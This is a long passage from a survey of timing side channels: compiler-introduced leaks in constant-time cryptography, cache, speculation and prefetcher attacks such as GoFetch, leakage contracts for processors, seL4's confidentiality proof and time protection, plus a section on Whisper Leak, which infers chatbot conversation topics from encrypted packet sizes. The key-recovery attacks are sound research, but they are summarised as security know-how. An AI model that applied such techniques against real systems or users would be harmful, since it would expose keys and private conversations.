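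Kaufmann and colleagues said the implementation followed RFC 7748, the internet standard for Curve25519. Bernstein (2017) disputed this, because the standard requires that the arithmetic not leak information about the numbers involved. On that reading, source code cannot comply by itself, because leakage depends on the compiler, the libraries and the processor. This seems the more useful interpretation, although it means a program can stop complying even if its source code hasn't changed.

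Kyber's reference code had the same problem. Kyber is a method for establishing shared keys that is meant to resist quantum computers, and the US standards agency NIST has standardised it as ML-KEM. The programmers had followed the constant-time rule in the source code, but Purnal (2024) reported in *Compiler-introduced timing leak in Kyber reference implementation* that Clang compiler versions 15 to 18 could turn part of it into a branch on secret data. A rough demonstration on a laptop recovered a key in under 10 minutes. PQShield, the company that discovered the leak, warns that compilers can silently introduce such flaws into previously secure code.

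*Do Compilers Break Constant-time Guarantees?* (2025) presents a tool that checks programs compiled with any of six widely used compilers. In tests on five cryptographic libraries and the finalists of a NIST competition for lightweight cryptography, the tool found 1,063 violations of the constant-time rule in 53 of 76 algorithms. Some violations give an attacker no usable signal, but even one invalidates a claim that the compiled program is constant-time.

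One remedy is to switch off the compiler optimisations that cause the leaks. *Fun with flags* (2025) reports that disabling a few of them in GCC and LLVM removed every leak that the compilers had introduced when compiling constant-time source code, with little loss of speed. Developers can use this fix immediately, but the evidence for it comes from experiments on particular programs and compilers. According to NVD's *CVE-2024-36405*, the official record of the Clang leak, compiler options may not be a reliable workaround.

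### Kyber's divisions

Kyber's reference code had another leak that involved no secret branch or address. The code divided secret-dependent numbers by 3,329, a constant in the design. Compilers usually replace division by a constant with a faster multiplication, so a programmer who inspected the compiled code could reasonably conclude that no division instruction remained. But when Bernstein and colleagues set GCC to optimize for size instead of speed, a common choice for embedded devices, it kept the division.

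The duration of that division depends on the number being divided. On one of the tested processors, the division takes 20 cycles longer once this number reaches 3,329. An attacker can send Kyber a ciphertext (an encrypted message) chosen to make one division slow if a particular coefficient of the secret key is 3 and fast if it is any of the other six possible values. Other ciphertexts distinguish the remaining values and target the other coefficients.

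The researchers recovered keys in all ten trials on a Raspberry Pi 2, in two to four hours each. A second leak, in another part of the code, was easier to exploit. On a small Arm Cortex-M4 processor, they recovered the key in about four minutes in all ten trials. When they timed the processor from a separate device instead of using its own cycle counter, the attack took about 20 minutes and also succeeded every time.

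Kyber was designed to stop attackers from learning anything by sending malformed ciphertexts. After decrypting a ciphertext, the program re-encrypts the resulting message and compares the output with the ciphertext it received. If they differ, it returns a fake key that the attacker cannot distinguish from a real one. The second leak occurs during this re-encryption, whose timing reveals which message the decryption produced. As with Lucky Thirteen, the attacker learns something about a failed decryption that the design was meant to hide.

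Some of Bernstein's co-authors found the first leak while formally verifying a version of Kyber written in Rust. They translated it into F\*, a language that supports machine-checked proofs, and labelled each value as secret or public. Their rules did not allow division on secret integers, so the checker immediately flagged the line containing one.

The checker missed the second leak because the researchers had labelled ciphertexts as public. That label is correct for a ciphertext sent over a network, but the ciphertext that Kyber recomputes internally is secret. Once they corrected the label, the checker flagged that division too. The guarantee covered only the source code, and the researchers warn that a compiler or processor could introduce new leaks.

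### Proofs that reach machine code

A proof about the compiler can extend such a guarantee to the compiled program. According to Conoly and colleagues, an earlier project adapted the proofs for 17 of the 20 stages of CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked correctness proof, to cover constant-time behaviour as well. That work assumed deterministic programs, which excludes many real ones. For example, a C program normally doesn't specify where in memory its temporary data will go, so the compiler has to choose.

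Conoly and colleagues proved a similar result without this restriction, for a compiler that translates Bedrock2, a C-like language, into RISC-V machine code. In the simplest case, they show that the compiled program's leakage trace is a fixed function of the source program's leakage trace, so if the source trace is the same for every secret, the compiled trace is too.

This argument fails if the compiler can choose the address of temporary data according to a secret bit, which is the refinement paradox again. The 2025 work excludes such choices with a rule similar to *Granite*'s. For a program that takes a public username and a secret passphrase, a single function must predict the leakage from the username for every passphrase. If the prover could choose a different function for each passphrase, the function could contain the passphrase, and the requirement would be useless.

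Conoly and colleagues checked their theorems with the Coq proof assistant and used them to verify several cryptographic routines from source code to machine code. This closes the gap that affected curve25519-donna and Kyber, at least for programs written in Bedrock2 and compiled with this compiler. The theorems cover only programs that finish, and they don't cover the processor, which the researchers leave to future work. The result therefore still depends on the leakage trace including everything about the program that affects the processor's timing.

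### Caches and speculation

The trace includes memory addresses because processors keep recently used data in caches, which are small, fast memories. Reading from a cache takes a few cycles, whereas reading from main memory can take hundreds. *GoFetch* (Chen, Wang et al., 2024) describes the usual attack in three steps. The attacker puts the cache into a known state, lets the victim's program run, and then checks what has changed. For instance, the attacker can fill part of the cache with its own data and later time how long it takes to read that data back. A slow read means the victim's program has displaced some of it, which narrows down the addresses the program used.

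If a program accesses a memory address that depends on a secret, a cache timing attack can reveal part of the secret. Caches move data in fixed-size lines, so the attacker learns which line the program used but not the position within it. With 32-byte lines, every bit of the address except the lowest five can leak. An ISA-level proof about the program's output would not cover this leak, because the ISA does not describe the cache. Constant-time code avoids the problem by never accessing an address that depends on a secret.

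Speculation can make even code that follows this rule insecure. A processor may predict which way a branch will go, carry on, and undo the results if the prediction was wrong. Reineke illustrates the danger with a simple variation of Spectre V1, an attack that exploits this mechanism. A program checks that a requested position lies within a list, reads the value there, and uses that value as the address for a second read. Secret data lies beyond the end of the list.

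Under the ISA's rules, the program never reads the secret, because the check rejects any position outside the list. Its leakage trace is the same for every secret, so it counts as constant-time. But if the processor wrongly predicts that the check will pass, it temporarily reads the secret and uses it as the address for a second read. When it detects the mistake, it restores the registers and memory but not the cache. The attacker can then learn about the secret by finding out which cache line the second read loaded.

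The model leaves out instructions that the processor runs after a mistaken prediction. Under the ISA, these instructions never ran, so the model has to include the mistaken predictions as well.

### A prefetcher that treats data as addresses

Chen and colleagues found a leak caused by prefetching, in which processors often try to load data into the cache before a program requests it. An ordinary prefetcher predicts the next address from the previous ones, which don't depend on secrets in constant-time code. Apple's M-series chips also have a data memory-dependent prefetcher, which inspects the values in memory and, if a value looks like an address, loads whatever is stored there. The leak can therefore occur even when the program uses no secret-dependent addresses and the processor predicts every branch correctly.

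Suppose a program combines a secret *s* with an attacker's input *x* and stores the result. The attacker can choose *x* so that the result looks like a valid address only if a guess about *s* is correct. The program never uses the result as an address, but the prefetcher does, which changes the cache in a way the attacker can detect. The attacker's own program has to be running on the same machine.

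An earlier study had found that the prefetcher became active only when a program accessed memory in an unusual way, which cryptographic code rarely does. Chen and colleagues showed that it can act on almost any address-like value that a program loads. They then extracted keys from four constant-time implementations on an Apple M1:

| Target | Time on the victim's machine | Further computation |
|---|---|---|
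| RSA in the Go library | 49 minutes | almost none |
| Diffie-Hellman in OpenSSL | 2.3 hours | almost none |
| Kyber | 59 minutes | 4.8 hours |
| Dilithium, a signature scheme | 9.9 hours | 4.6 hours |

The Dilithium attack also required about 4 billion signatures, which the researchers collected beforehand. The RSA attack uses an idea from Kocher's paper, comparing chosen messages with one of RSA's secret prime factors. Kocher suggested detecting a message smaller than the prime by its shorter processing time. In *GoFetch*, a smaller message instead stays unchanged during processing, so the address-like value inside it activates the prefetcher. Each comparison reveals one bit of the prime.

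All four targets followed the constant-time rule, but Chen and colleagues do not mention a machine-checked proof for any of them. A proof like the one for Bedrock2 would not have stopped the attack, because its leakage trace contains the addresses that the program uses but not those that a prefetcher derives from stored values. Conoly and colleagues write that the constant-time rule works with most hardware optimisations and that the exceptions become known as microarchitectural vulnerabilities. They are right, but a programmer cannot tell from the rule which optimisations in a new chip will be exceptions.

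The developers' responses depended on which attackers they considered relevant. OpenSSL's team said that attacks from another program on the same machine were outside its threat model, and Go's team rated the problem low severity. Programs can switch off the prefetcher on the M3 through a processor setting, but that setting doesn't affect the prefetcher on the M1 and M2. *GoFetch*, the project's website, reports that a developer later found a hidden switch for those chips, but macOS did not support it as of April 2024. Cryptographic code can also run on the M1's slower cores, which lack the prefetcher, although Apple could add it to those cores in a future chip without telling anyone.

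In the longer term, Chen and colleagues want processor makers to tell programmers about such behaviour and let them disable it. Running time would still be affected by slower physical processes, such as the changes in clock speed with power consumption that the Hertzbleed attack exploits.

### Topics of encrypted chatbot conversations

Timing can also reveal information about an AI system's output as it travels over a network. Chatbots usually send their answers a few words at a time, as they generate them. TLS encrypts the words, but each encrypted piece is as long as the original plus a constant. Someone watching the connection can therefore learn the size of each piece and the delays between them. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) used these sizes and delays to identify conversations about a chosen topic.

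The researchers asked 28 language models 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering, repeating each version 100 times. For comparison, they also asked 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers to distinguish the two kinds of conversation and tested them on versions of the target question left out of training. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 98%, where 100% is perfect. Packet sizes alone were usually enough, though timing helped with some models. Amazon's Nova models were the least vulnerable, at 71% to 78%.

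The researchers also projected that, if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned the topic, an eavesdropper could identify 5% to 20% of these conversations for 17 models without any false alarms.

This projection is less certain than it sounds because the test used at most 11,716 unrelated questions, and could easily have produced no false alarms even if the true rate were 1 in 20,000. At that rate, an eavesdropper who monitored 100,000 ordinary conversations and ten about money laundering would flag about five of the ordinary ones by mistake. If the eavesdropper detected one of the ten, only one flag in six would be right. The main result, that encrypted traffic reveals a lot about the topic, doesn't depend on the projection.

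McDonald and Bar Or stress that they did not break TLS. Security definitions for encryption commonly treat message length as public. In the standard test that AlFardan and Paterson describe, an attacker tries to tell which of two messages was encrypted, and the messages must have the same length because otherwise length alone could give the answer away. This is reasonable for a single message, whose length may reveal little, but a chatbot's answer consists of many small pieces, and the sequence of their lengths can reveal much more.

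Chatbot services also use optimisations like those in processors. McDonald and Bar Or describe earlier attacks on systems that generate easily predicted words faster, and on systems that respond faster when they have already processed a similar prompt for another user. Constant-time machine code could still leak in these ways if the service's software makes response times depend on what people write.

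Network traffic is a counterexample to the claim that an AI's answer affects only one reader's screen. Two answers whose successive parts differ in length produce different packets, and every machine along the route can see the difference, even if the connection is private in the world model.

McDonald and Bar Or tested adding random padding, grouping several words into each packet, and inserting extra packets. Each defence made the attack less effective, but none stopped it completely. Several providers introduced initial countermeasures after the researchers contacted them. A service could make its traffic independent of the answer by sending packets of one size at fixed intervals for a fixed period. Short answers would then waste capacity, and long ones would have to be cut off or delayed.

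## Leakage contracts between software and processors

A constant-time program can still leak if its leakage trace omits something that affects the processor's timing, as with Apple's prefetcher. Programmers cannot fix this by themselves, because processor makers publish too little about the microarchitecture, and a future chip can add a leak without breaking any ISA guarantee. Chip designers cannot prevent leaks by themselves either, because some programs leak on any processor. Reineke's example is a program that waits one second if a secret bit is 1 and 100 seconds if it is 0.

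A *leakage contract* adds to the ISA a list of what each instruction may reveal, such as the address of every memory access and the second operand of every multiplication. Programmers must keep secrets out of everything on the list, and processor designers must ensure that the processor reveals nothing else. The constant-time rule already assumed such a list, but only programmers followed it.

### Contract traces and attacker traces

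Reineke's definitions compare the ISA, treated as a machine that executes one instruction per step, with the processor, which advances one clock cycle per step. Besides the registers and memory that the ISA describes, the processor has hidden state such as cache contents.

A *contract trace* records what the contract lists for each instruction when a program runs on the ISA. An *attacker trace* records what an attacker sees in each cycle when the same program runs on the processor. The attacker is a function from the processor's state to observations, like the observer in Goguen and Meseguer's definition. In Reineke's examples, the attacker sees in each cycle whether an instruction *retires*, meaning that its result becomes final.

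Let *s* stand for the initial registers and memory, including the program, and *h* for the initial hidden state. Write *C*(*s*) for the contract trace and *A*(*s*, *h*) for the attacker trace. The processor satisfies the contract if, for all *s*, *s*′ and *h*:

> if *C*(*s*) = *C*(*s*′), then *A*(*s*, *h*) = *A*(*s*′, *h*).

So if the attacker can tell two runs apart, their contract traces must differ as well.

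A program is noninterferent under the contract if *C*(*s*) = *C*(*s*′) whenever *s* and *s*′ are starting states that contain the program and differ only in secret data. On a processor that satisfies the contract, the attacker traces are then equal, so the program is noninterferent there too. Reineke takes this theorem, which has a two-step proof, from a 2021 paper by Guarnieri and colleagues. It lets a programmer prove a cryptographic library secure once for every processor that satisfies the contract, while a designer separately proves once that a processor satisfies the contract for every program.

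Both runs start from the same hidden state *h*, because different cache contents could otherwise change the timing whatever the program did. The theorem therefore doesn't apply if an earlier program left a secret in the cache. Differences in starting state can also affect testing. In early experiments for *Coverage-Guided Pre-Silicon Fuzzing of Open-Source Processors based on Leakage Contracts*, the researchers found "leaks" that they could not reproduce, probably because resetting the simulated processor left old data in its caches and buffers.

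A contract limits what execution time can depend on but does not specify how many cycles anything takes. A designer can therefore make a circuit faster without invalidating any program's proof, provided the new circuit still satisfies the contract.

### Three contracts for one divider

Reineke's toy processor, which divides by 0 or 1 in 1 cycle and by anything else in 32, has only one other instruction, which loads a constant into a register. (Dividing by zero is legal here and returns −1 in an earlier version of the example.)

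The table compares three contracts on two pairs of runs. Each run performs one division, and the dividend is 0 throughout.

| What the contract reveals about a division | Divisor 7 or 8 | Divisor 0 or 42 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole divisor | traces differ | traces differ |
| Whether the divisor is 0 or 1 | traces match | traces differ |
| Only the dividend | traces match | traces match |
| *Cycles the division takes* | *32 or 32* | *1 or 32* |

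A contract is *sound* for a processor if the processor satisfies it. The first contract is sound because two runs can take different times only if they differ in a divisor or in which instructions are divisions, and the contract trace shows both. The second is also sound, and tighter because it reveals only what affects the timing. The third is unsound because dividing by 0 and dividing by 42 give the same contract trace, but the attacker sees one result 31 cycles earlier than the other.

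The tighter contract benefits programmers because it allows some safe programs that the first contract rejects. A program that divides a secret number by 7 is noninterferent under both sound contracts. But suppose a program takes a secret between 0 and 100, adds 2, and divides by the result. The first contract rejects this program because the divisor is secret, even though the division takes 32 cycles for every secret. The second contract allows it because the divisor is never 0 or 1.

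Contracts can also cover speculation. In the Spectre example, the contract trace is the same for every secret, so a processor whose timing reveals the secret violates the contract. Its designers then have to fix the processor. If they can't, they can offer a weaker contract whose trace also includes what happens on mispredicted branches. Programmers then have to keep secrets out of those branches as well.

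### Automatic proofs for small processors

Wang, Mohr and colleagues (2023) presented LeaVe in *Specification and Verification of Side-channel Security for Open-source Processors via Leakage Contracts*. It was the first tool to prove that a processor satisfies a leakage contract at register-transfer level, where designers describe a circuit's registers and how their values change from one cycle to the next.

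The definition of satisfaction involves four traces, two from the ISA and two from the processor. Wang and colleagues proved that if the processor computes correct results, a tool can reconstruct the contract traces from the instructions the processor retires. The tool then needs only two copies of the processor. With this change, checking one simple design took less than 2 hours instead of 33. LeaVe assumes that the results are correct, so someone has to check this separately.

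LeaVe starts with a long list of guesses, mostly that a particular register or wire has the same value in both copies. It searches for a cycle that breaks a guess, discards the guesses that fail, and repeats until the rest hold in every possible cycle. If the remaining guesses imply that both copies always retire instructions at the same time, the proof is complete. In effect, LeaVe automates most of the search for a grouping of states that meets Rushby's step-consistency condition.

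The tool also has to look ahead. A slow division delays the processor many cycles before the division retires, so the attacker sees a difference before the contract trace contains anything that permits it. For Ibex, a production-quality processor for small devices, LeaVe had to look 38 cycles ahead. The other two designs are simpler, and all three implement versions of RISC-V.

| Processor | What the contract has to reveal | Time to prove |
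|---|---|---|
| DarkRISCV, two stages | which instructions run | 7 minutes |
| DarkRISCV, three stages | which instructions run | 11 minutes |
| Sodor | the above and branch outcomes | 98 minutes |
| Ibex, default | the above, whether a divisor is 0, and whether memory accesses start at a word boundary | 25 hours |
| Ibex with a one-line cache | instructions, branch outcomes, whether a divisor is 0, and memory addresses | 23 hours |
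| Ibex with a variable-time multiplier | the same as default Ibex, plus the numbers multiplied | 22 hours |

Ibex has a real version of the toy divider's shortcut. Its division takes 1 cycle if the divisor is 0 and 37 cycles otherwise. Sodor's leak is harder to anticipate. Sodor always predicts that a branch will not be taken, so it discards partly completed work and loses time whenever one is taken. This happens even if the branch's target is the next instruction, in which case the same instructions run whether or not the branch is taken. A contract that reveals only the sequence of instructions would not account for this difference in timing.

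These proofs assume that no interrupts or exceptions occur and that programs use only legal, unprivileged instructions. The attacker sees only when instructions retire.

LeaVe checks an existing contract. *Synthesis of Sound and Precise Leakage Contracts for Open-Source RISC-V Processors* (Wang, Mohr and colleagues, 2025) introduces LeaSyn, a tool that writes the contract automatically. The user supplies a set of possible leaks, such as "the divisor" or "whether the divisor equals 0". LeaSyn simulates many pairs of short programs and picks the combination of leaks that accounts for every timing difference while distinguishing as few equally fast pairs as possible. It then searches for leaks that the contract misses, revising the contract until it finds no more, and LeaVe attempts the full proof.

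On the toy divider, LeaSyn's first contract reveals only whether an instruction loads a constant. LeaSyn then finds that dividing by 0 and dividing by 5 take different times, so it adds the divisor to the contract. With a more detailed set of possible leaks, its final contract reveals whether the divisor is 0 and, separately, whether it is 1. This is slightly looser than Reineke's contract, because the processor treats 0 and 1 alike.

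LeaSyn produced sound contracts for all six processors in the table, in about 3 to 45 hours each. For five of them, the attacker could distinguish more than 99% of the test pairs that the contract separated, but for Ibex with a cache, only 58%. That cache reveals only whether a program uses the same address twice in a row. No item in the set expressed this, so LeaSyn had to reveal the full address of every load. A computer can therefore ensure that a contract misses no leaks visible to a chosen attacker, but the contract's precision still depends on which items people included in the set.

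### Processors that reorder instructions

Faster processors execute instructions out of order and speculate about what comes next, which makes them much harder to verify. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *RTL Verification for Secure Speculation Using Contract Shadow Logic*, report that LeaVe could neither find bugs in a simplified out-of-order processor nor prove it secure. In their method, the processor's designers add a monitoring circuit that reconstructs the contract trace from completed instructions. The circuit doesn't affect the processor, and the designers remove it before manufacture.

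Tan and colleagues tested the method on one in-order and three out-of-order processors, some with added defences. It verified all the secure designs, whereas the straightforward comparison of four machines verified none of them within seven days. Their attacker is stronger than LeaVe's because it also sees the addresses on the memory bus. On BOOM, a more complex open-source processor, the method found attacks that exploit several kinds of misprediction.

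The proofs for BOOM are limited. Tan and colleagues describe one, produced with the tool UPEC, that relied on a conservative defence that delays loads until the processor has resolved all earlier branches. Reineke mentions another tool, VeloCT, that identifies instructions safe to use on secrets. It excludes branches and memory accesses even when they involve only public data, so few useful programs would qualify.

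### Proofs that include interrupts and correctness

*Granite* drops two of LeaVe's assumptions. It proves that the processor computes correct results, and it allows interrupts. Its main example is a four-stage processor that has branch prediction and runs a subset of RISC-V. The proof uses Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq.

The proof uses a second copy of the processor, called a shadow core, that contains dummy data in place of secrets. Wherever a secret could affect timing, the shadow core uses the contract trace instead. For example, the contract reveals whether either number in a multiplication is zero. If one is, the shadow core multiplies zeros, and otherwise it multiplies nonzero numbers. The proof shows that the shadow core's timing always matches the real core's, so the timing can depend only on public data and on what the contract reveals.

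At first they could not complete the proof because the contract's constant-time rule didn't list writes to a special register. This register stores the address the processor jumps to when an interrupt arrives, so a program that writes a secret to it can affect what the processor does next. The earlier compiler proof by Conoly and colleagues had missed this too. Trying to prove the lower level exposed a gap in the description above it, which is a good reason to do such proofs even for a contract that looks complete.

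The researchers also built a program checker and proved it sound, which took them about two days. The checker accepted a compiled version of the encryption program Salsa20 in under a second. Combining the two proofs gives a theorem that the program's secrets do not affect the timing of the processor's output signals. The contract isn't part of the theorem's statement, so an error in the contract cannot undermine it.

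Readers still have to trust the definition of what the attacker sees, a model of memory, Rocq, and 200 lines of code that translate the design into a standard hardware language. *Granite* does not verify real caches, and it covers only one thread running a program that cannot modify itself. Within those limits, the method seems practical to extend, since adding branch prediction took less than a day and required no change to the specification.

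### Speculation in a capability architecture

*SCHERI* (Song, Bognar and colleagues, 2026) applies the constant-time guarantee to CHERI, an architecture that replaces ordinary pointers with *capabilities*, which are unforgeable references that limit which memory a program can access. The paper shows that two earlier proposals for secure speculation on CHERI still leak. One of them prevents speculative code from using a capability it shouldn't have, but doesn't prevent it from leaking secrets that the program may legitimately read.

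The other, BLACKOUT, marks secret data and prevents marked data from affecting timing. Its weakness is in the stack, where a program keeps temporary data for its functions. Some of this data is secret, but the capability for the stack is not marked secret. After a misprediction, code can read a secret through that capability, and the processor treats the value as public. Song and colleagues demonstrated two such attacks on a BLACKOUT prototype.

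Song and colleagues' design, SCHERI, reverses the default by treating the stack capability as secret and marking the public values that a program saves on the stack. They prove that any program that is constant-time without speculation remains constant-time with speculation on SCHERI.

This proof concerns a formal model of the processor, whereas LeaVe and *Granite* work on circuit designs. Tan and colleagues warn that higher-level models can overlook small components. They cite Foreshadow, an attack that extracted data from the fastest cache in Intel processors. Intel responded by clearing that cache when the processor switches between programs, but later attacks extracted data from small buffers that Intel's fix did not clear. A SCHERI chip would need a further proof that its circuit matches the model.

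### Testing larger and commercial processors

When a processor is too complex to verify, researchers test it for contract violations. The fuzzing study that had trouble resetting its simulator tested BOOM and a simpler processor called Rocket. Its tool generates a program with two sets of data and discards the pair if the contract traces differ. Otherwise, it simulates both runs, and if they finish at different times, the processor has violated the contract.

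The researchers left out multiplication because its variable timing would have produced violations almost immediately. They also tried prioritizing tests that made the two copies' internal registers differ in rare ways. On Rocket, this covered about twice as many kinds of difference as selecting tests without prioritizing them, and on BOOM, greater coverage led to violations sooner.

Commercial processors are harder to test because their designs are secret. The tool Revizor runs programs on the finished chip with pairs of inputs that the contract treats as identical, then uses known cache attacks to look for differences. According to Reineke, Revizor can automatically find several known speculative leaks, including Spectre, and later versions of the method discovered new ones in Intel and AMD processors. However, Revizor measures less of the chip than the attacker in a proof can observe,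 so it could miss a leak that leaves no sign in the measured part of the cache.

Processor makers now offer some timing guarantees of their own. Arm's Data-Independent Timing (DIT) and Intel's Data Operand Independent Timing (DOIT) are modes in which a listed set of instructions take the same time whatever data they process. RISC-V has proposed a similar guarantee, called Zkt, that is always on. These guarantees could naturally become contracts that reveal every operand of unlisted instructions but not the data operands of listed ones.

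Reineke explains that this doesn't work yet because the guarantees do not rule out timing differences caused by speculation. When a program uses only listed instructions on a secret, a misprediction might still lead the processor to briefly use the secret in an unlisted instruction that the program would never have reached. The contract trace wouldn't include that instruction, but the instruction could affect the timing. A contract would therefore have to describe speculation too, and how to do this precisely for DIT, DOIT and Zkt is still an open question. Even for listed instructions, Intel's and RISC-V's guarantees allow timing to depend on addresses and on constants written into the instructions.

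### Knox and Parfait

Some devices, such as a hardware security module that stores a key and answers a few kinds of request, run only one program. Researchers can compare such a device as a whole with a specification of its application, without an instruction-level contract in between. In 2022, Anish Athalye, Frans Kaashoek and Nickolai Zeldovich introduced a verification framework called Knox and a security definition called *information-preserving refinement*, which requires the device to reveal no more than its specification does, even to someone who reads the signals on its wires in every cycle.

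A device that runs the 16-byte password check cannot satisfy strict noninterference, but it can satisfy information-preserving refinement, which lets it reveal the answer and nothing else. In effect, someone who knows the requests and the specified answers, but not the password, must be able to predict everything on the wires. The device fails if it stops at the first wrong byte, because two wrong guesses can then get the same answer at different times. It can pass if it always compares all 16 bytes and the timing of the rest of its circuit doesn't depend on secrets either.

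Unlike ordinary refinement, information-preserving refinement also covers variables that the specification omits, provided they appear on the wires in the circuit model.

Parfait, which Athalye and colleagues published in 2024, connects an application specification to a circuit. According to *Granite*, Parfait's proof covers a specific program on a minimal RISC-V processor, PicoRV32, and doesn't provide a general method for building and verifying software and hardware separately. A leakage contract is more reusable, because the same processor proof applies to every program that follows the contract.

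### What the attacker in these proofs cannot see

SCHERI's broad threat model allows the attacker to run programs on the same processor, manipulate its branch predictions, and observe its caches, its rollbacks after mispredictions, and competition for its internal resources. But Song and colleagues exclude power analysis, electromagnetic emissions, and attacks that deliberately cause faults. Tan and colleagues also exclude power. *Granite* excludes power, radiation, timing within a clock cycle, and attacks that require physical access.

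The transfer theorem has the same limits, because it applies only to the attacker for whom the processor satisfies the contract. Researchers have added power consumption to the attacker's view for Ibex, using "power contracts".

Some of the excluded effects can still cause timing differences. These proofs measure time in clock cycles, so they do not cover the changes in clock speed that the Hertzbleed attack exploits.

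## The seL4 kernel's confidentiality proof and the work to add time to it

A leakage contract protects a secret only if the program that handles the secret follows the contract. A program written to leak will break it on purpose, so the operating system has to stop the signal from reaching anyone. Lampson assigned this task to the operating system in 1973.

seL4 is a small operating-system kernel with machine-checked proofs of correctness and security. In 2013 its developers proved noninterference for the kernel's C code, using a hardware model without caches or a precise clock. A group at the University of New South Wales has been trying to add both to the model since 2018.

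### What the 2013 proof covers

Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013), in *seL4*, proved that the kernel's 8,830 lines of C enforce a policy about which partitions may send information to which others. A partition is a group of programs together with their memory and the kernel's records about them. It can be as large as a copy of Linux with all its applications. The proof assumes an attacker who controls the code in every partition, knows how the system works, and tries to learn the private contents of a partition that the policy protects.

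The kernel runs the partitions in turn on a single processor core, following a fixed, public schedule. The definition of security compares two runs in which the observing partition starts with the same contents, as does every partition that may send it information, directly or through others. The contents of the remaining partitions can differ. After any number of steps, the observing partition's contents must still be the same in both runs. The definition doesn't require the kernel to hide how many steps another partition has taken, because the schedule already determines that.

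Murray and colleagues proved confidentiality for an abstract specification of the kernel. An earlier proof, which took about 25 person-years, had shown that the C code refines this specification, so the result also holds for the C code. The confidentiality proof took about 51 person-months, 23 of which went into removing from the specification nondeterministic choices that programs could observe, because refinement could have turned them into leaks. Some of those choices depended on kernel data that the specification had left out.

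The theorem applies only to systems set up in a certain way:

- Only the timer may interrupt the processor. Programs that control other devices have to keep checking them instead.
- No device may read or write memory directly, without going through the processor.
- Partitions cannot remove the communication channels between them.

The rule about removing channels comes from a leak that the proof exposed. In seL4, a program can use an object such as a message queue only if it has a capability, a reference that the kernel stores with the program's rights to the object. The kernel destroys an object when someone deletes the last capability to it. The effect of deleting a capability therefore depends on whether another partition still has one, which can leak one bit of information. People who had worked on seL4 for years had not explicitly considered this. Murray and colleagues fix it by keeping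 a spare copy of every shared capability where no partition can reach it, so that no partition can delete the last one.

They also assumed that the hardware, the compiler, the start-up code and 450 lines of assembly code were correct.

### What the hardware model leaves out

The theorem covers storage channels through memory, the processor's registers and the kernel's own data. It does not cover hardware timing, because the model represents time only as a series of timer ticks. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (Heiser, Klein and Murray, 2019) states that the approach has no concept of time and so cannot support any claim about timing channels.

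The developers already knew of one such channel in 2013. The kernel ignores interrupts while it carries out a request, so a partition that makes a long request just before its turn ends delays the next partition's start. By choosing whether to cause this delay, it can send a bit to any partition with a precise clock. Shared caches provide another channel. Murray and colleagues argued at the time that nobody could fully rule out timing channels on ordinary hardware, and that the best anyone could do was to lower their data rates.

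The model can also omit some of the processor's storage. Suppose programmers adapt the kernel to a processor with extra registers and forget to clear them when switching partitions. One partition could leave a message in them for the next, and the proof might still succeed.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* is unusually frank about this. The confidentiality proof rests on an assumption that the hardware model captures every relevant information channel, and the developers write that they know it doesn't. The theorem remains valid because it is a statement about the model. On the real machine, it protects secrets only from an observer who is limited to the channels in the model.

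An omitted variable can also change variables that the model includes. When a spy program reads a precise clock, the reading goes into a register, which seL4's model includes. But Murray and colleagues assume that a program's behaviour depends only on modelled registers and memory. In the model, two runs that start with the same registers and memory must therefore end with the same clock reading, although on a real machine the readings can differ. A world model that omits a variable could likewise mispredict the variables it includes.

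According to seL4's list of assumptions, the kernel's integrity proof does not need the assumption about information channels. The proof limits which modelled data a partition may change, and leaving traces in a cache does not change that data. A claim that an AI's output is confined also concerns integrity, but unmodelled changes can violate it. If the output is supposed to change nothing outside one screen, any change elsewhere is a counterexample, even if it is unmodelled and nobody learns a secret from it.

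Proofcraft, a company that works on seL4's proofs, has since extended the confidentiality proof to AArch64, the 64-bit Arm architecture that most phones use. Proofcraft had already proved correctness and integrity for AArch64, so this completes the proof that seL4 isolates applications there. seL4's announcement cites the same list of assumptions, so this proof also leaves out timing.

### Partition, flush and pad

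Operating systems already keep programs out of each other's memory. In *Time Protection* (2018), Ge and three colleagues argued that operating systems should also isolate the parts of the processor that affect timing, and built an experimental version of seL4 that did so.

Suppose a Trojan and a spy run in separate partitions (called *domains* in the papers on time protection) that take turns on one core, and the policy forbids the Trojan from sending the spy anything. The Trojan can still signal by displacing the spy's data from the caches. Time protection closes this channel by partitioning some of the hardware, flushing the rest, and padding the time of each switch between partitions.

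The kernel *partitions* the large caches outside the core. Where these caches store a piece of data depends on its physical address, so the kernel can control where a domain's data goes by choosing which memory to give the domain, a technique called cache colouring. On a chip with 16 colours, the kernel could assign eight to the Trojan and the other eight to the spy, so neither could displace the other's data from these caches.

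The kernel's own code also leaves traces in these caches, so each domain gets its own copy of the kernel. Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*. Their Trojan sent a one by making a particular request to the kernel and a zero by doing nothing, while the spy timed the same request. When the domains shared a kernel, each attempt carried 0.0096 bits on average. Even at that rate, an ideal encoding could send a 128-bit key in roughly 13,000 attempts. With separate kernels, this fell to 0.0001 bits, which is no more than sampling error would produce if there were no channel.

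The kernel *flushes* the state inside the core at every switch between domains, resetting it to fixed contents. It flushes the core's caches because they are too small to divide and are indexed by virtual addresses, which can overlap between programs and which the kernel doesn't control. Branch predictors and similar components also keep traces of what ran recently, so the kernel has to reset them too.

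Flushing takes longer when a cache holds more changed data that the processor must write back to memory, so the duration of the flush could itself carry a message. The kernel therefore *pads* each switch by waiting until a fixed time before it starts the next domain. Sison, Buckley and colleagues (2023), in *Formalising the Prevention of Microarchitectural Timing Channels by Operating Systems*, calculate this time by adding four worst-case delays to *T*, the moment when the timer should end the current turn:

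> start of next domain = *T* + *w*<sub>0</sub> + *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> + *w*<sub>3</sub>

Here *w*<sub>0</sub> is the longest time needed to finish handling another interrupt, *w*<sub>1</sub> to flush the kernel's shared data from the outer caches, *w*<sub>2</sub> to flush the core, and *w*<sub>3</sub> to change domains. If these were 5, 10, 20 and 5 microseconds, the next domain would always start 40 microseconds after *T*, even if the switch took only 12.

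Devices need similar treatment because a Trojan could start a device operation that finishes during the spy's turn. The device would then interrupt the spy, which could detect the gap in its own execution. To prevent this, the kernel lets each device interrupt only during its own domain's turn. This also removes the 2013 proof's ban on device interrupts, at least in the design.

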